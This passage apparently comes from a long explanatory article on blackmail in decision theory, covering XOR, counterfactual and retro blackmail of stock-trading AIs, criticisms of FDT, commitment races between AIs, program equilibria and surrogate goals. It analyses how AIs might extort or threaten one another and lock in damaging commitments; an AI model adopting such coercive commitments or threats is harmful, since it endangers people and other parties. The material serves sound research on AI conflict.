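The question of credibility remains, but it now applies to the builders. Once they have received the help they wanted and the AI is ready, they gain nothing by leaving the punishment in the program. They could remove it before switching the AI on, and people who expected this would have little reason to help. To be believed, the builders would have to commit themselves visibly, for example by giving control of the code to someone who would refuse to change it. Their targets also have ordinary defences, such as reporting the builders to the police, persuading others not to join, or making sure that nobody builds the AI in that form, which is what Roko wanted his readers to do about CEV.

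## Which decision theories give in to blackmail

Whether a threat is worth making depends on how its target makes decisions. A decision theory is exploitable if its followers predictably lose to people who profit from knowing they follow it. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein used three blackmail problems to look for this weakness. In each, a wealthy AI plays the stock market, and a researcher known for honesty has its source code and can predict its choices perfectly.

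### Paying for good news

In the evidential blackmail problem, an AI has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. The AI puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4 per cent, and a scandal would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there will be a scandal and predicts whether the AI would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message in only two cases: if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. The message explains this rule and asks for the $100 million.

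An AI that follows EDT pays. Once the message has arrived, paying would prove that there is no scandal, so the AI would lose only the $100 million payment, while refusing would prove that there is a scandal, which would cost it $150 million. Yet the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal.

The cost of this habit is easy to work out. An AI that always pays receives the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6 per cent of the time, and loses $100 million. In the remaining 0.4 per cent of cases it receives no message and loses $150 million to the scandal. Its expected loss is

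0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million.

An AI that always refuses loses money only if there is a scandal, so its expected loss is 0.004 × $150 million, or $0.6 million. Scandals are equally common for an AI that pays, but its expected loss is $99.6 million higher, which is the amount the researcher can expect to collect.

Yudkowsky and Soares retold the problem with a homeowner, a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage, and a letter demanding $1,000. They called it XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "one or the other but not both", and used it to answer the tickle defence of EDT. According to that defence, people with enough self-knowledge can escape the smoking lesion problem, because someone who has already noticed her craving for cigarettes learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking. The defence fails against XOR blackmail because the link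 between paying and termites does not depend on a craving or any other trait that the homeowner could notice first. Given the letter, she has termites if and only if she refuses to pay. A homeowner who follows EDT therefore pays, even if she already knows that she will.

Followers of CDT and FDT both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each has received the letter and has termites. The follower of CDT thinks that if he had paid, he would still have the letter and the termites, which would mean that a perfect predictor had made a mistake. The follower of FDT thinks that if she were someone who paid, the letter would not have come. They agree that paying would not have got rid of the termites.

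### Paying to stop a threat

Counterfactual blackmail involves a real threat of harm, unlike evidential blackmail. The researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the AI at least $150 million each. After its release, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the AI can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only if the AI is almost certain to pay.

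Once the virus is out, an AI that follows CDT compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of at least $150 million, and pays. An AI that follows EDT does the same, since it can already see the virus. The researcher can foresee this, so he or she releases the virus. If the AI had been certain to refuse, the researcher would not have released the virus and the AI would have lost nothing.

As in Newcomb's problem, CDT favours committing in advance. If the AI learned that the researcher was about to steal its code, it would give something up for a chance to bind itself to refuse. A programmer who followed CDT would also build an AI that refuses.

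Soares and Fallenstein designed the retro blackmail problem to show why it is not enough to let the AI rewrite itself before anyone threatens it.

### When the blackmailer has the original code

In retro blackmail, the virus, the damage and the demand are the same, but the researcher has stolen a copy of the AI's original source code. The AI can rewrite itself after the theft, before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows this and has to predict from the old code whether and how the AI will rewrite itself.

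If the AI is the kind that would bind itself to refuse, the researcher can deduce this from the original code and will not release the virus. An AI that follows CDT nevertheless declines to bind itself, for the following reasons:

1. The researcher's decision depends on what a copy of the AI, run from the original code, would do.
2. The AI has no causal influence over the copy, so it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own.
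3. If the copy binds itself, the researcher does not release the virus, and the AI loses nothing whether it binds itself or not.
4. If the copy does not bind itself, the researcher releases the virus. The AI then loses $150 million if it has bound itself, and $100 million if it has not.
5. Binding itself therefore never helps the AI and could cost it an extra $50 million.

The copy goes through the same steps and also declines. The researcher sees this, releases the virus and collects $100 million.

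The AI might even pay to stay exploitable. Suppose somebody offers to install the commitment for free, and the AI is certain that the copy will go without it. The AI would reason that the commitment would raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million, so it should pay any sum below $50 million to prevent the installation. Soares and Fallenstein put the payment at $49 million, which would bring the AI's total loss to $149 million. If the AI assigned only a probability *q* to the copy going without the commitment, it would pay up to *q* × $50 million.

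An earlier opportunity to make the repair would not help either. Even before the theft, the AI can reason that anyone who later steals the original code will consult a version of the AI from before the commitment, so it never sees a reason to make the repair, even when it first runs. Its builders could have made the repair, but only before they finished the code.

A follower of EDT would probably do better here. As in the copy prisoner's dilemma, it would treat its own choice as strong evidence of the copy's choice. It would therefore have reason to bind itself, since doing so would suggest that the copy had done the same and that no virus was coming. But if it could not bind itself before the release, it would pay, as it does in counterfactual blackmail.

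### Choosing a policy

An AI can avoid counterfactual blackmail without binding itself in advance if it always does what it would have bound itself to do. To manage this, it chooses between policies instead of single acts, as a follower of UDT does. MacDermott and colleagues wrote the difference as a change in what the AI calculates. A follower of CDT looks for the act *d* with the highest value of

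E[U | do(*d*), *o*],

where E[U] is expected utility, *o* is what the AI has observed, and "do" means setting the act from outside while leaving everything unchanged except its effects. An updateless follower of CDT looks for the policy π with the highest value of

E[U | do(π)].

The second formula omits the observation. If the researcher reads the AI's current code, the AI's policy helps cause the researcher's prediction. A policy of paying leads to the release of the virus and a loss of $100 million, while a policy of refusing leads to neither. The AI therefore adopts the policy of refusing, and would refuse even if it saw the virus. Soares and Fallenstein compared this to acting as if the AI could not tell whether it was really seeing the virus or was only part of the blackmailer's prediction.

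MacDermott and colleagues pointed out that both changes to the formula are necessary. An AI that compared policies but still took the virus's release as given would pay, since no policy could undo it.

The same method helps followers of EDT. Before any message arrives in evidential blackmail, they can work out that a policy of paying costs $100.2 million and a policy of refusing costs $0.6 million. An updateless follower of EDT therefore chooses to refuse and ignores the message when it comes.

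Updateless CDT still gives in to retro blackmail. The researcher now bases the prediction on the original code, and the AI's present policy has no causal effect on a copy run from that code. The AI therefore goes through the same five steps as before and pays. For the same reason, an updateless CDT agent takes one box when both boxes are transparent but defects against an exact copy of itself.

### Supposing that the algorithm had chosen differently

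This leaves out the connection between the AI and the copy, which always give the same answer. Soares and Fallenstein proposed capturing it by imagining that the algorithm itself gave a different answer from its actual one wherever it runs. They called such suppositions logical counterfactuals.

In retro blackmail, the AI would reason that if its algorithm accepts the commitment, the copy will too, so the researcher will foresee a refusal and nobody will lose anything. If the algorithm declines, so will the copy, and the AI will lose $100 million. The AI therefore accepts. UDT and FDT combine this reasoning with the choice of policies, so agents that follow them resist both counterfactual and retro blackmail.

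However, nobody has a general method for working out what would follow if an algorithm gave a different answer, which Yudkowsky and Soares described as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. A deterministic algorithm has only one possible output for a given input, so the question is like asking what the world would be like if a correct sum had a different total. With an exact copy of the AI, the answer seems obvious, but if the blackmailer has only a rough model, it is unclear how much of the model should change. Researchers can learn the effects of an act by assigning it at random, but MacDermott and colleagues noted that there is no known equivalent for changing an algorithm everywhere at once. When Yudkowsky and Soares analyse a blackmail problem, they specify in the problem itself which predictions depend on the agent's algorithm.

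### Refusing with the letter in hand

Yudkowsky and Soares analyzed a version of counterfactual blackmail with smaller sums, which they called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that sends the target a letter when it starts, then publishes the information unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay.

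Followers of CDT and EDT would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, so they pay. A follower of FDT who receives the letter considers two possible outputs of her decision procedure. If the output is to pay, the blackmailer will have predicted it and sent the letter, and she loses $1,000. If the output is to refuse, the blackmailer will have predicted that and left her alone. She therefore refuses, and a blackmailer who never makes mistakes never sends her the letter.

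A fallible blackmailer makes the choice harder. Let *e* be the probability that she wrongly expects a person who refuses to pay. People who pay always lose $1,000, and people who refuse lose *e* × $1,000,000 on average, so refusing is the better policy only if *e* is below 0.1 per cent. At 0.09 per cent, refusing costs $900 on average. The follower of FDT still refuses, even though the letter in her hand shows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will now cost her $1,000,000. At 0.11 per cent, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares's text has 0.011 per cent, apparently a slip.)

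In general, a follower of FDT refuses when the blackmailer's error rate is lower than the demand divided by the threatened loss. In counterfactual blackmail that ratio is 100/150, so an AI following FDT would refuse even if the researcher were wrong about two in five of the AIs that refuse. If the demand is small and the punishment is terrible, however, refusing is worthwhile only if the blackmailer predicts extremely accurately. FDT therefore protects its followers only when refusing makes the threat sufficiently unlikely, which requires both accurate enough prediction and a blackmailer who would not threaten someone certain to refuse.

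### Objections from philosophers

Schwarz had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a related paper by Levinstein and Soares (2020), later presented FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines a blackmailer who demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet about something that would ruin the victim if it became public. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay but occasionally makes mistakes, and the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. A follower of FDT would refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz objects that this victim has already been blackmailed, so refusing can no longer prevent it.

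Under the formula for mechanical blackmail, a follower of FDT for whom ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. Such accuracy makes the case extremely unusual, but this does not answer the objection, since Schwarz can stipulate any degree of accuracy. He conceded that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises.

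MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, described an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if they take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. If she had predicted left, she would have left that box empty. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face another predictor. MacAskill argued that an agent following FDT would take the left box, even with the bomb in it.

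The calculation resembles the one for blackmail. A policy of taking the right box costs $100, and a policy of taking the left box carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. Beforehand, the left-box policy looks better unless burning to death is as bad as losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill thinks that recommending the left box violates one of the most basic requirements of a decision theory, which is that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one.

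### Does doing better make a theory right?

Schwarz also questioned whether followers of FDT end up better off, arguing that the answer depends on what one compares. Among people who have already received a blackmailer's demand, followers of CDT do better because they pay and avoid ruin. Over a lifetime, followers of FDT may do better because they receive fewer demands. Schwarz agreed that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average, but thought it fairer to compare how people handle the same decisions, however those decisions arose.

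Schwarz also described a case in which, he argued, followers of FDT do worse over their whole lives. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the son would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under FDT, he should therefore have children, even though he already exists and his choice can't change that. A reader replied that the story fails if every ancestor reasons identically, because each generation needs an earlier one that had already made the choice. Schwarz answered that he had meant only a significant probability that the father's decision matched the son's.

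MacAskill asked what it means to say that FDT gets the most utility. It could mean that FDT picks the best act in a given situation, or that FDT is the best procedure to follow throughout life. If Yudkowsky and Soares meant the best procedure, whether they are right depends on the world, because in a society that burned followers of FDT at the stake, almost any other procedure would be better.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already set such cases aside as unfair. They compare theories only on problems where the outcome depends on what people do, not on which theory leads them to do it. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critique published in June 2026, gives another such case, in which a government tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A reply on LessWrong pointed out that one can invent a similar punishment for any theory. The reply answers the torture example well but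 leaves fairness vague, and Yudkowsky and Soares admitted that they could not define it precisely. In one of their examples, a person punishes anyone who acts like a copy of one particular follower of FDT. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet that follower is always punished, while others may not be.

### Which predictions the target can influence

MacAskill's other objections are more relevant to when FDT protects people from blackmail. A predictor could make predictions without running anyone's algorithm, knowing only that most Scots take one box and most English people take two. A follower of FDT would normally treat this as a correlation that their own choice cannot change. Similarly, if a blackmailer threatened everyone from a country where most people pay, one person's refusal would not change the blackmailer's prediction, so a follower of FDT would pay, just as a follower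 of CDT would.

Abram Demski, a decision theory researcher who commented on MacAskill's essay, was not sure that taking one box is desirable when the prediction is so crude. He also suggested that there might be a weak connection in such cases. If a Scottish person's reasoning was partly shaped by a story that a tenth of Scots read as children, then supposing that she reasoned differently might mean supposing that the story's other readers did too. A change in a tenth of the population might still be too small to affect the prediction.

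MacAskill also doubted that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever an ordinary one doesn't, and omits it whenever the ordinary one shows it. The two machines compute the same thing if the sign's meaning is reversed abroad and different things if it isn't, but nothing inside them settles which is the case. Schwarz had a related worry about supposing that an algorithm gave an impossible output. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, so one could prove that if FDT recommended taking two boxes, the opaque box would contain a round square.

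Demski accepted that defining logical counterfactuals is a serious problem, but thought that other theories would eventually face it too. The physical behaviour of a deterministic machine is also mathematically determined, so even a follower of CDT who imagines it acting differently is imagining something impossible. If Demski is right, the problem gives no reason to prefer CDT, but followers of FDT still cannot say, in many realistic cases, whether refusing would have kept the blackmailer away.

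### Judging by the odds beforehand

Demski's main reply to the bomb case was to propose judging a policy by its expected utility before anyone has observed anything, using the probabilities that define the problem. By that standard, taking the left box is an excellent bet, even though it loses in this case. Someone who calls the choice irrational because they burn to death is like a gambler who accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and calls the bet irrational after losing.

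MacAskill had objected to this standard in his essay. If you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches but have since found that you prefer hummus, judging by your earlier beliefs seems to mean choosing avocado. Demski answered that a policy can take new information into account, and that the best policy beforehand is to eat whichever sandwich you turn out to like. Ignoring an observation helps only when someone else's behaviour depends on how you would respond to it.

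This reply shows that refusing blackmail can be the best choice by a clear standard, but not why a person holding the letter should adopt that standard. Unlike a gambler who has already lost, that person still has a decision to make and can pay. Demski pointed out that followers of CDT would often choose to follow something like FDT in future problems, while followers of FDT would not want to switch. Critics can accept this and still hold that a good disposition sometimes leads to a bad act.

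MacAskill held roughly that view. He suggested using CDT to evaluate dispositions and rules as well as acts. In blackmail cases, it could then be right to become someone who refuses, even though refusing is the wrong act once the demand has arrived. Schwarz proposed changing what the agent wants. Someone so proud that he would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than pay would refuse while following CDT. In the virus problems, refusing costs $50 million more than paying, so the AI would have to value defiance at more than $50 million. If its builders included this preference in the original code, it would also be safe from retro blackmail. But like an agent that follows FDT, it would lose heavily whenever a blackmailer threatened it by mistake.

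### FDT as a theory of commitment

More recently, Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, tried to end the dispute by giving up the claim that refusing is rational. Schmied observed that both sides agree people should bind themselves in advance, if they can, to refuse a blackmailer who predicts them accurately. Schmied therefore suggested making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. People who have made this commitment refuse blackmail out of loyalty to their earlier selves, without having to believe that they can change the past. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would study how people should bind their future selves to act irrationally.

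The recommendations are the same as FDT's. In Schmied's retelling of the bomb case, a person who has made the commitment weeps, reaches for the safe box, and finally takes the bomb. Schmied acknowledged that whether anybody could keep such a commitment is an empirical question. Philosophers have long debated whether a rational agent can stick to a plan that conflicts with her present preferences. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that she can.

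The proposal works best for people who make the commitment before anybody has modelled them closely. Schmied argued that humans are in this position, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves accurately enough for it to matter. Retro blackmail remains a problem for an AI that follows CDT if someone else already has its original code, because the AI has no reason to adopt a commitment that covers predictions based on that code.

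One LessWrong reader objected to the change, thinking it more important to establish what "rational" means than to make the recommendations easier to accept. Schmied does not regard commitment theory as the final answer. It is part of a series of posts, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which Schmied introduced by arguing that the complete theory requires metaphysical claims. But a blackmailer can gain the same amount whether people refuse because they think it rational or because they once promised to.

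### How exploitable each theory is

The critics mostly dispute whether refusing is rational. Their objections leave the case against CDT in counterfactual blackmail largely intact, because a blackmailer can still take money from selfish people if he knows they follow CDT and can make a threat that is impossible to withdraw. Schwarz and MacAskill both proposed avoiding this by changing people's values or dispositions. The claim that FDT solves retro blackmail is less secure, because it depends on logical counterfactuals that nobody has fully defined.

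Suppose an acausal threat comes from a threatener in a distant part of the universe who can model the target but will never find out what the target does. Giving in has no effect on whether the threatener punishes the target, so a follower of CDT ignores the threat. A follower of EDT may give in, because refusing would be evidence that the threatener had predicted a refusal and would punish it. CDT doesn't give the same protection against the AI in Roko's argument, because that AI could examine records of what people did. A follower of FDT would also ask whether the AI would have any reason to adopt a policy of punishment if people like her refused.

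The table shows what an AI would do in the blackmail problems if the blackmailer predicted it perfectly.

| The AI follows | Evidential (XOR) blackmail | Counterfactual and mechanical blackmail | Retro blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | Pays | Pays | Probably binds itself to refuse if it can do so in time; otherwise pays |
| **CDT** | Refuses | Pays | Declines to bind itself, then pays |
| **Updateless EDT** | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses, if its policy is evidence of the copy's |
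| **Updateless CDT** | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| **FDT or UDT** | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses, given a workable account of logical counterfactuals |
| **CDT, with a strong enough preference for defying blackmailers** | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses, if the original code includes the preference |

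## Can an agent commit to refusing all threats?

The usual reply to blackmail, including acausal blackmail, is that a rational agent ignores it, so rational blackmailers leave that agent alone. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a version of this idea in 1984. In his example, two people share a desert island and can read each other's dispositions perfectly. One has a bomb and has made himself a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, and he uses this to enslave the other. The slave escapes by becoming a "threat-ignorer", because the master can see the change and has no reason to make further threats.

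Parfit added that the master had been foolish. He could have announced beforehand that he would carry on as before whatever the slave turned into, and the slave would then have gained nothing by changing. Refusing all threats works against someone who can still be deterred, but threateners can also commit themselves.

### When both sides can commit

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) described what happens when each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The first to throw away the steering wheel wins, but if both throw it away at once, they crash. Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents who choose acts purely for their expected consequences and ignore how a situation arose. He called such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone who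 will probably give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is at stake.

In this setting, an agent moves "first" if the other agent works out what it has committed to and adapts, regardless of which one committed earlier in time. Agents who cannot communicate learn about each other's commitments only by thinking, so an agent that thinks for longer may discover a demand that it would then prefer to meet. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, while it still knows little, even though both would do better if both thought for longer.

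In the threat game, such a race can lead two sensible agents to the worst outcome. Suppose a target believes that a share *c* of senders have committed to threatening everybody, while the rest threaten only those who would pay. The target loses 3 units if its policy is to pay and 10*c* on average if its policy is to refuse, so refusing is better if *c* is below 0.3. Suppose a sender believes that a share *r* of targets will refuse whatever happens, while the rest will pay any sender that has already committed. By committing, the sender gains 3(1 − *r*) − *r*, or 3 − 4*r*, on average, which is positive if *r* is below 0.75. If the target expects one committed sender in ten and the sender expects one committed target in ten, both commit. The sender then gets −1 and the target −10, although neither miscalculated.

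Agents who only want to protect themselves can come into conflict in the same way. Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely but define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose each AI could get up to 10 units from a deal, and every unit the first AI takes beyond 5 reduces the second AI's gain by two. The Nash solution gives the first AI 5 and the second 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 6⅔. If each AI favours the solution that gives it more, the first demands 6⅔ and the second demands 10. No deal can meet both demands, so each AI sees the other as the bully.

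One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, and that it might have less reason than a person to worry about retaliation or its reputation. Kokotajlo was not certain the problem was big, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on it.

### Refusing in proportion

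Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. His example is a version of the ultimatum game, in which two players share $10 if they agree on a division and get nothing if they don't. Yudkowsky considers $5 fair. If someone has committed to demanding $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that person gets slightly less than $5 on average. He would agree to a demand for $9 slightly less than 5/9 of the time. Asking for $5 is then the best anyone can do, however early they commit. Under the same rule, the target in the threat game would pay slightly less than a quarter of the time.

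If someone makes the $6 demand despite this policy, accepting it would leave Yudkowsky with $4, while following his rule leaves him with about $3.33 on average. That loss is worthwhile only if the policy makes such demands rare enough.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argued that committing to fair demands solves the whole problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt the same policy or the other side chooses whatever policy is best against yours. The second assumption is doubtful because the other side may refuse to adapt to your demands for fear of exploitation, just as you refuse to adapt to theirs.

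The argument for the first assumption is that highly capable agents will all discover the best way to bargain. DiGiovanni gave several reasons to doubt this. AIs might have to make important bargains before they are that capable. The best way to bargain also depends on whom an AI expects to bargain with, and AIs with different histories may have different expectations. Even two AIs that accept the same decision theory might model a situation differently, so one AI's choice to be fair need not imply that the other will be fair too.

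Martín Soto, a researcher who has worked on updateless agents with Demski, made a related objection. A rival could check what Yudkowsky considers fair and punish him more the further that is from the rival's own view. If refusing unfair demands is a good way to change a rival's incentives, the rival can use the same argument to try to change Yudkowsky's idea of fairness. Yudkowsky answered that he would refuse anything less than $9 from such an opponent, who would then gain nothing by being more sophisticated. Soto pointed out that the person refusing loses money too.

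### Why updateless agents can still collide

Updateless agents can act as if they had already made the right commitments, so they might seem to have no reason to hurry. DiGiovanni accepted that this could prevent mistakes that come from overlooking something, provided the agent can really decide this way and others believe that it does. But if two such agents each disregard what they have learned about the other's demand, they are again playing Chicken, with both choosing at once. Each has a reason to hold out if it originally believed the other would probably yield, and the two may have started with different beliefs.

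Soto described this as a trade-off between learning and bargaining power. If an agent's choice depends on what a rival does, the agent can avoid a fight, but a rival who foresees this can exploit it. An agent that ignores what the rival does keeps its bargaining power but may act on foolish early beliefs. Learning everything and deciding later what to ignore does not remove the trade-off, because that decision would depend on what the agent had learned.

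Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. This addresses the fear of learning, but the agent still has to decide which of its earlier beliefs to rely on, and those beliefs may have been poor.

One partial remedy is to let agents reconsider their commitments. *Open-minded updatelessness* points out that being unaware of a possibility is different from considering it unlikely. The paper proposes that an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility should revise the beliefs it started with and use them to reassess its commitments. This could help an AI that had committed to one idea of fairness because it had never thought of another, but not an AI that had considered its rival's idea of fairness and still expected to gain by ignoring it.

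Another remedy is to add an escape clause. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, discusses this in an April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a disputed resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both might lock in the demand before either discovers the clash. They could instead commit to demanding 60 per cent unless the other has made an incompatible commitment. But a rival that knows about this exception can exploit it by making a high demand, so each AI may prefer a commitment without the exception.

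### Programs that can read each other

AIs might be able to show each other their source code, which would make their commitments visible. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program has exactly the same text and defects otherwise. A player who submits anything else makes the other program defect, so neither gains by switching. Even players who follow CDT can cooperate this way, because each program causally affects what the other does.

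A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player can gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz worked out which results such programs can sustain, using each player's security level, which is the highest payoff a player can still get when the others do their worst. For player *i* it is

*v*ᵢ = min max *u*ᵢ,

where *u*ᵢ is the player's payoff, the maximum is over the player's own strategies, and the minimum is over the strategies of everyone else. Tennenholtz proved that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if some combination of strategies produces it and it gives every player at least their security level.

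To prove this, Tennenholtz wrote a program that lists what each player should do. If everyone submits this program, they all follow the list. If one player submits something different, the other programs choose the acts that hold that player to their security level, so the player cannot gain by deviating. Game theorists call results like this folk theorems. The older ones concern repeated games, where players can punish someone in later rounds, while Tennenholtz's program punishes in the same round.

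Players in Tennenholtz's model randomise independently. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 working paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, ext ​ended the result for two players to outcomes that need a shared lottery. In one of its examples, two firms can each enter a market. If both enter, each earns 1. If only one enters, it earns 10 and the other earns nothing. Conditional commitments let the firms use a lottery that neither controls to decide which one enters, so each earns 5 on average. The commitments are voluntary because each firm can choose to play without one.

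These results don't rule out extortion in the threat game. The sender's security level is 0, because it can do nothing. The target's is −3, because the sender can threaten it and the target can then limit its loss by paying. The payoffs from extortion (3, −3) and from no threat (0, 0) both meet these levels, so programs can sustain either outcome. In the extortion equilibrium, the target pays, and the sender's program would threaten it even if the target submitted a program that refuses. In the no-threat equilibrium, the sender does nothing, and the target's program would refuse if the sender submitted a program that threatens.

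Programs can even sustain an outcome that is wasteful for both players. Suppose the sender threatens 40 per cent of the time and the target pays half of the time when threatened. The sender's average payoff is 0.4 and the target's is −2.6. Both are above the players' security levels, even though the sender punishes the target in one game in five. Both players would do better if the sender threatened 30 per cent of the time and the target always paid. Mutual transparency therefore doesn't rule out blackmail, or even ensure that the sender never carries out a threat.

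It also doesn't ensure that the programs will be in equilibrium. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two people use AI assistants to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Suppose each person thinks the other's program will probably yield to one that always picks its user's favourite slot. Each then does best by submitting a program that always picks their own favourite. The programs can read each other perfectly, but neither can yield, so the meeting never happens.

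### Telling threats from trades

Even an agent that can commit in time needs to know which proposals to refuse. Suppose a seller values a painting at $90 and knows that a buyer would pay $200. She commits to rejecting any offer below $180. If the buyer offers $150, she has to turn down a sale that would benefit them both, just as a committed blackmailer whose victim refuses has to carry out a punishment that hurts both sides. Most people would call the seller's commitment hard bargaining rather than blackmail, because they see her keeping the painting as the default. A rule against giving in to anyone who has committed to act against their own interest would also prevent many ordinary trades.

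A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* gave an example in which the default is less clear. Firefighters go on strike, and their union and the city government accuse each other of endangering people. The union is making a threat if the baseline is that the firefighters work for their current pay, but it is offering a trade if the baseline is that nobody owes the city their labour. The city could also be the blackmailer, if it owes the firefighters better pay and is relying on their reluctance to let people die. Another commenter compared the dispute to the game of Chicken. If the baseline is that both sides show restraint, each is blackmailing the other when both take a hard line.

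A more promising test in the same discussion is to ask what you would want other people to do beforehand. You would want a trader to choose you but a blackmailer to choose somebody else, because paying traders gives them more reason to stock things you want, while paying blackmailers gives them more reason to look for your secrets. This test doesn't require a view about who deserves what, but it gives a mixed answer about the firefighters. The city wants people to train as firefighters but not to prepare for strikes, and higher pay might encourage both.

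Nesov suggested that people may feel that something is blackmail because their minds have already concluded, by a process they don't understand, that they should not cooperate. "Blackmail" might then not be a feature of the situation at all. If so, a programmer who tells an AI to refuse blackmail has left out the hardest part of the instructions, which is how to decide when not to cooperate. An AI could perhaps learn to recognise blackmail from examples of human judgements. But an adversary with a copy of the AI could then search for demands that exploit it without seeming like blackmail.

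### Bargaining rules that do not reward threats

Some proposed bargaining rules are meant to remove any advantage from making threats. Bargaining rules usually start from a disagreement point, which is what each side gets without a deal. Suppose the players in the threat game can transfer any amount and agree to split the gains from a deal equally. If the disagreement point is the punishment, which gives the sender −1 and the target −10, a deal saves 11 units. Each side gains 5.5, so the target pays the sender 4.5. If the sender could do twice as much damage, the target would pay 9.5, so the sender benefits from being more dangerous under this rule.

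A threat-resistant rule would use a disagreement point that leaves out anything the parties do purely to gain leverage. In the threat game that point is 0 for each player, so the target pays nothing. The rule works only if both sides accept it and agree about which acts are purely for leverage. In the firefighters' strike, the two sides would probably disagree about that.

DiGiovanni examined a procedure that Yudkowsky suggested for agents who disagree about what is fair. Each agent first proposes the deal it considers fair, then a series of deals that are increasingly bad for itself and slightly worse for the other agent. For example, an agent might propose (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98), where the first number is its own payoff. Unless their ideas of fairness are very different, the agents should eventually reach a deal that both accept. They lose a little compared with the best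 deals, but they avoid conflict, and neither can gain by adopting a more self-serving idea of fairness.

DiGiovanni objected that an agent might refuse to take part in the procedure. Suppose an AI called Clippy is confident that another AI, Friendly, will back down if there is a risk of a fight. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear a damaging fight and may demand more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demands, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which may be much harder than verifying an ordinary promise.

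### Surrogate goals

Other proposals are meant to limit the damage when agents do threaten each other. An agent with a surrogate goal cares about something extra so that other agents will threaten that instead of what it originally cared about. For example, the target in the threat game might adopt a strong aversion to a meaningless pattern appearing on a screen. It would give in as readily to prevent the pattern as to prevent the real harm. If displaying the pattern lowers the sender's payoff by 0.9 units and doing the real harm lowers it by 1, the sender will prefer to threaten the pattern. If the target then refuses, the sender displays the pattern instead of doing the real harm.

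A surrogate goal does not protect the target from extortion, since a target who would have paid 3 units still does. It may even make threats slightly more attractive. If the target pays with probability *p*, the threatener's expected payoff from a threat is now 3*p* − 0.9(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* exceeds about 23 per cent, compared with 25 per cent before. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that a surrogate goal might also lead the threatener to demand very slightly more. The effect is small as long as the new punishment is only slightly cheaper for the threatener than the old one.

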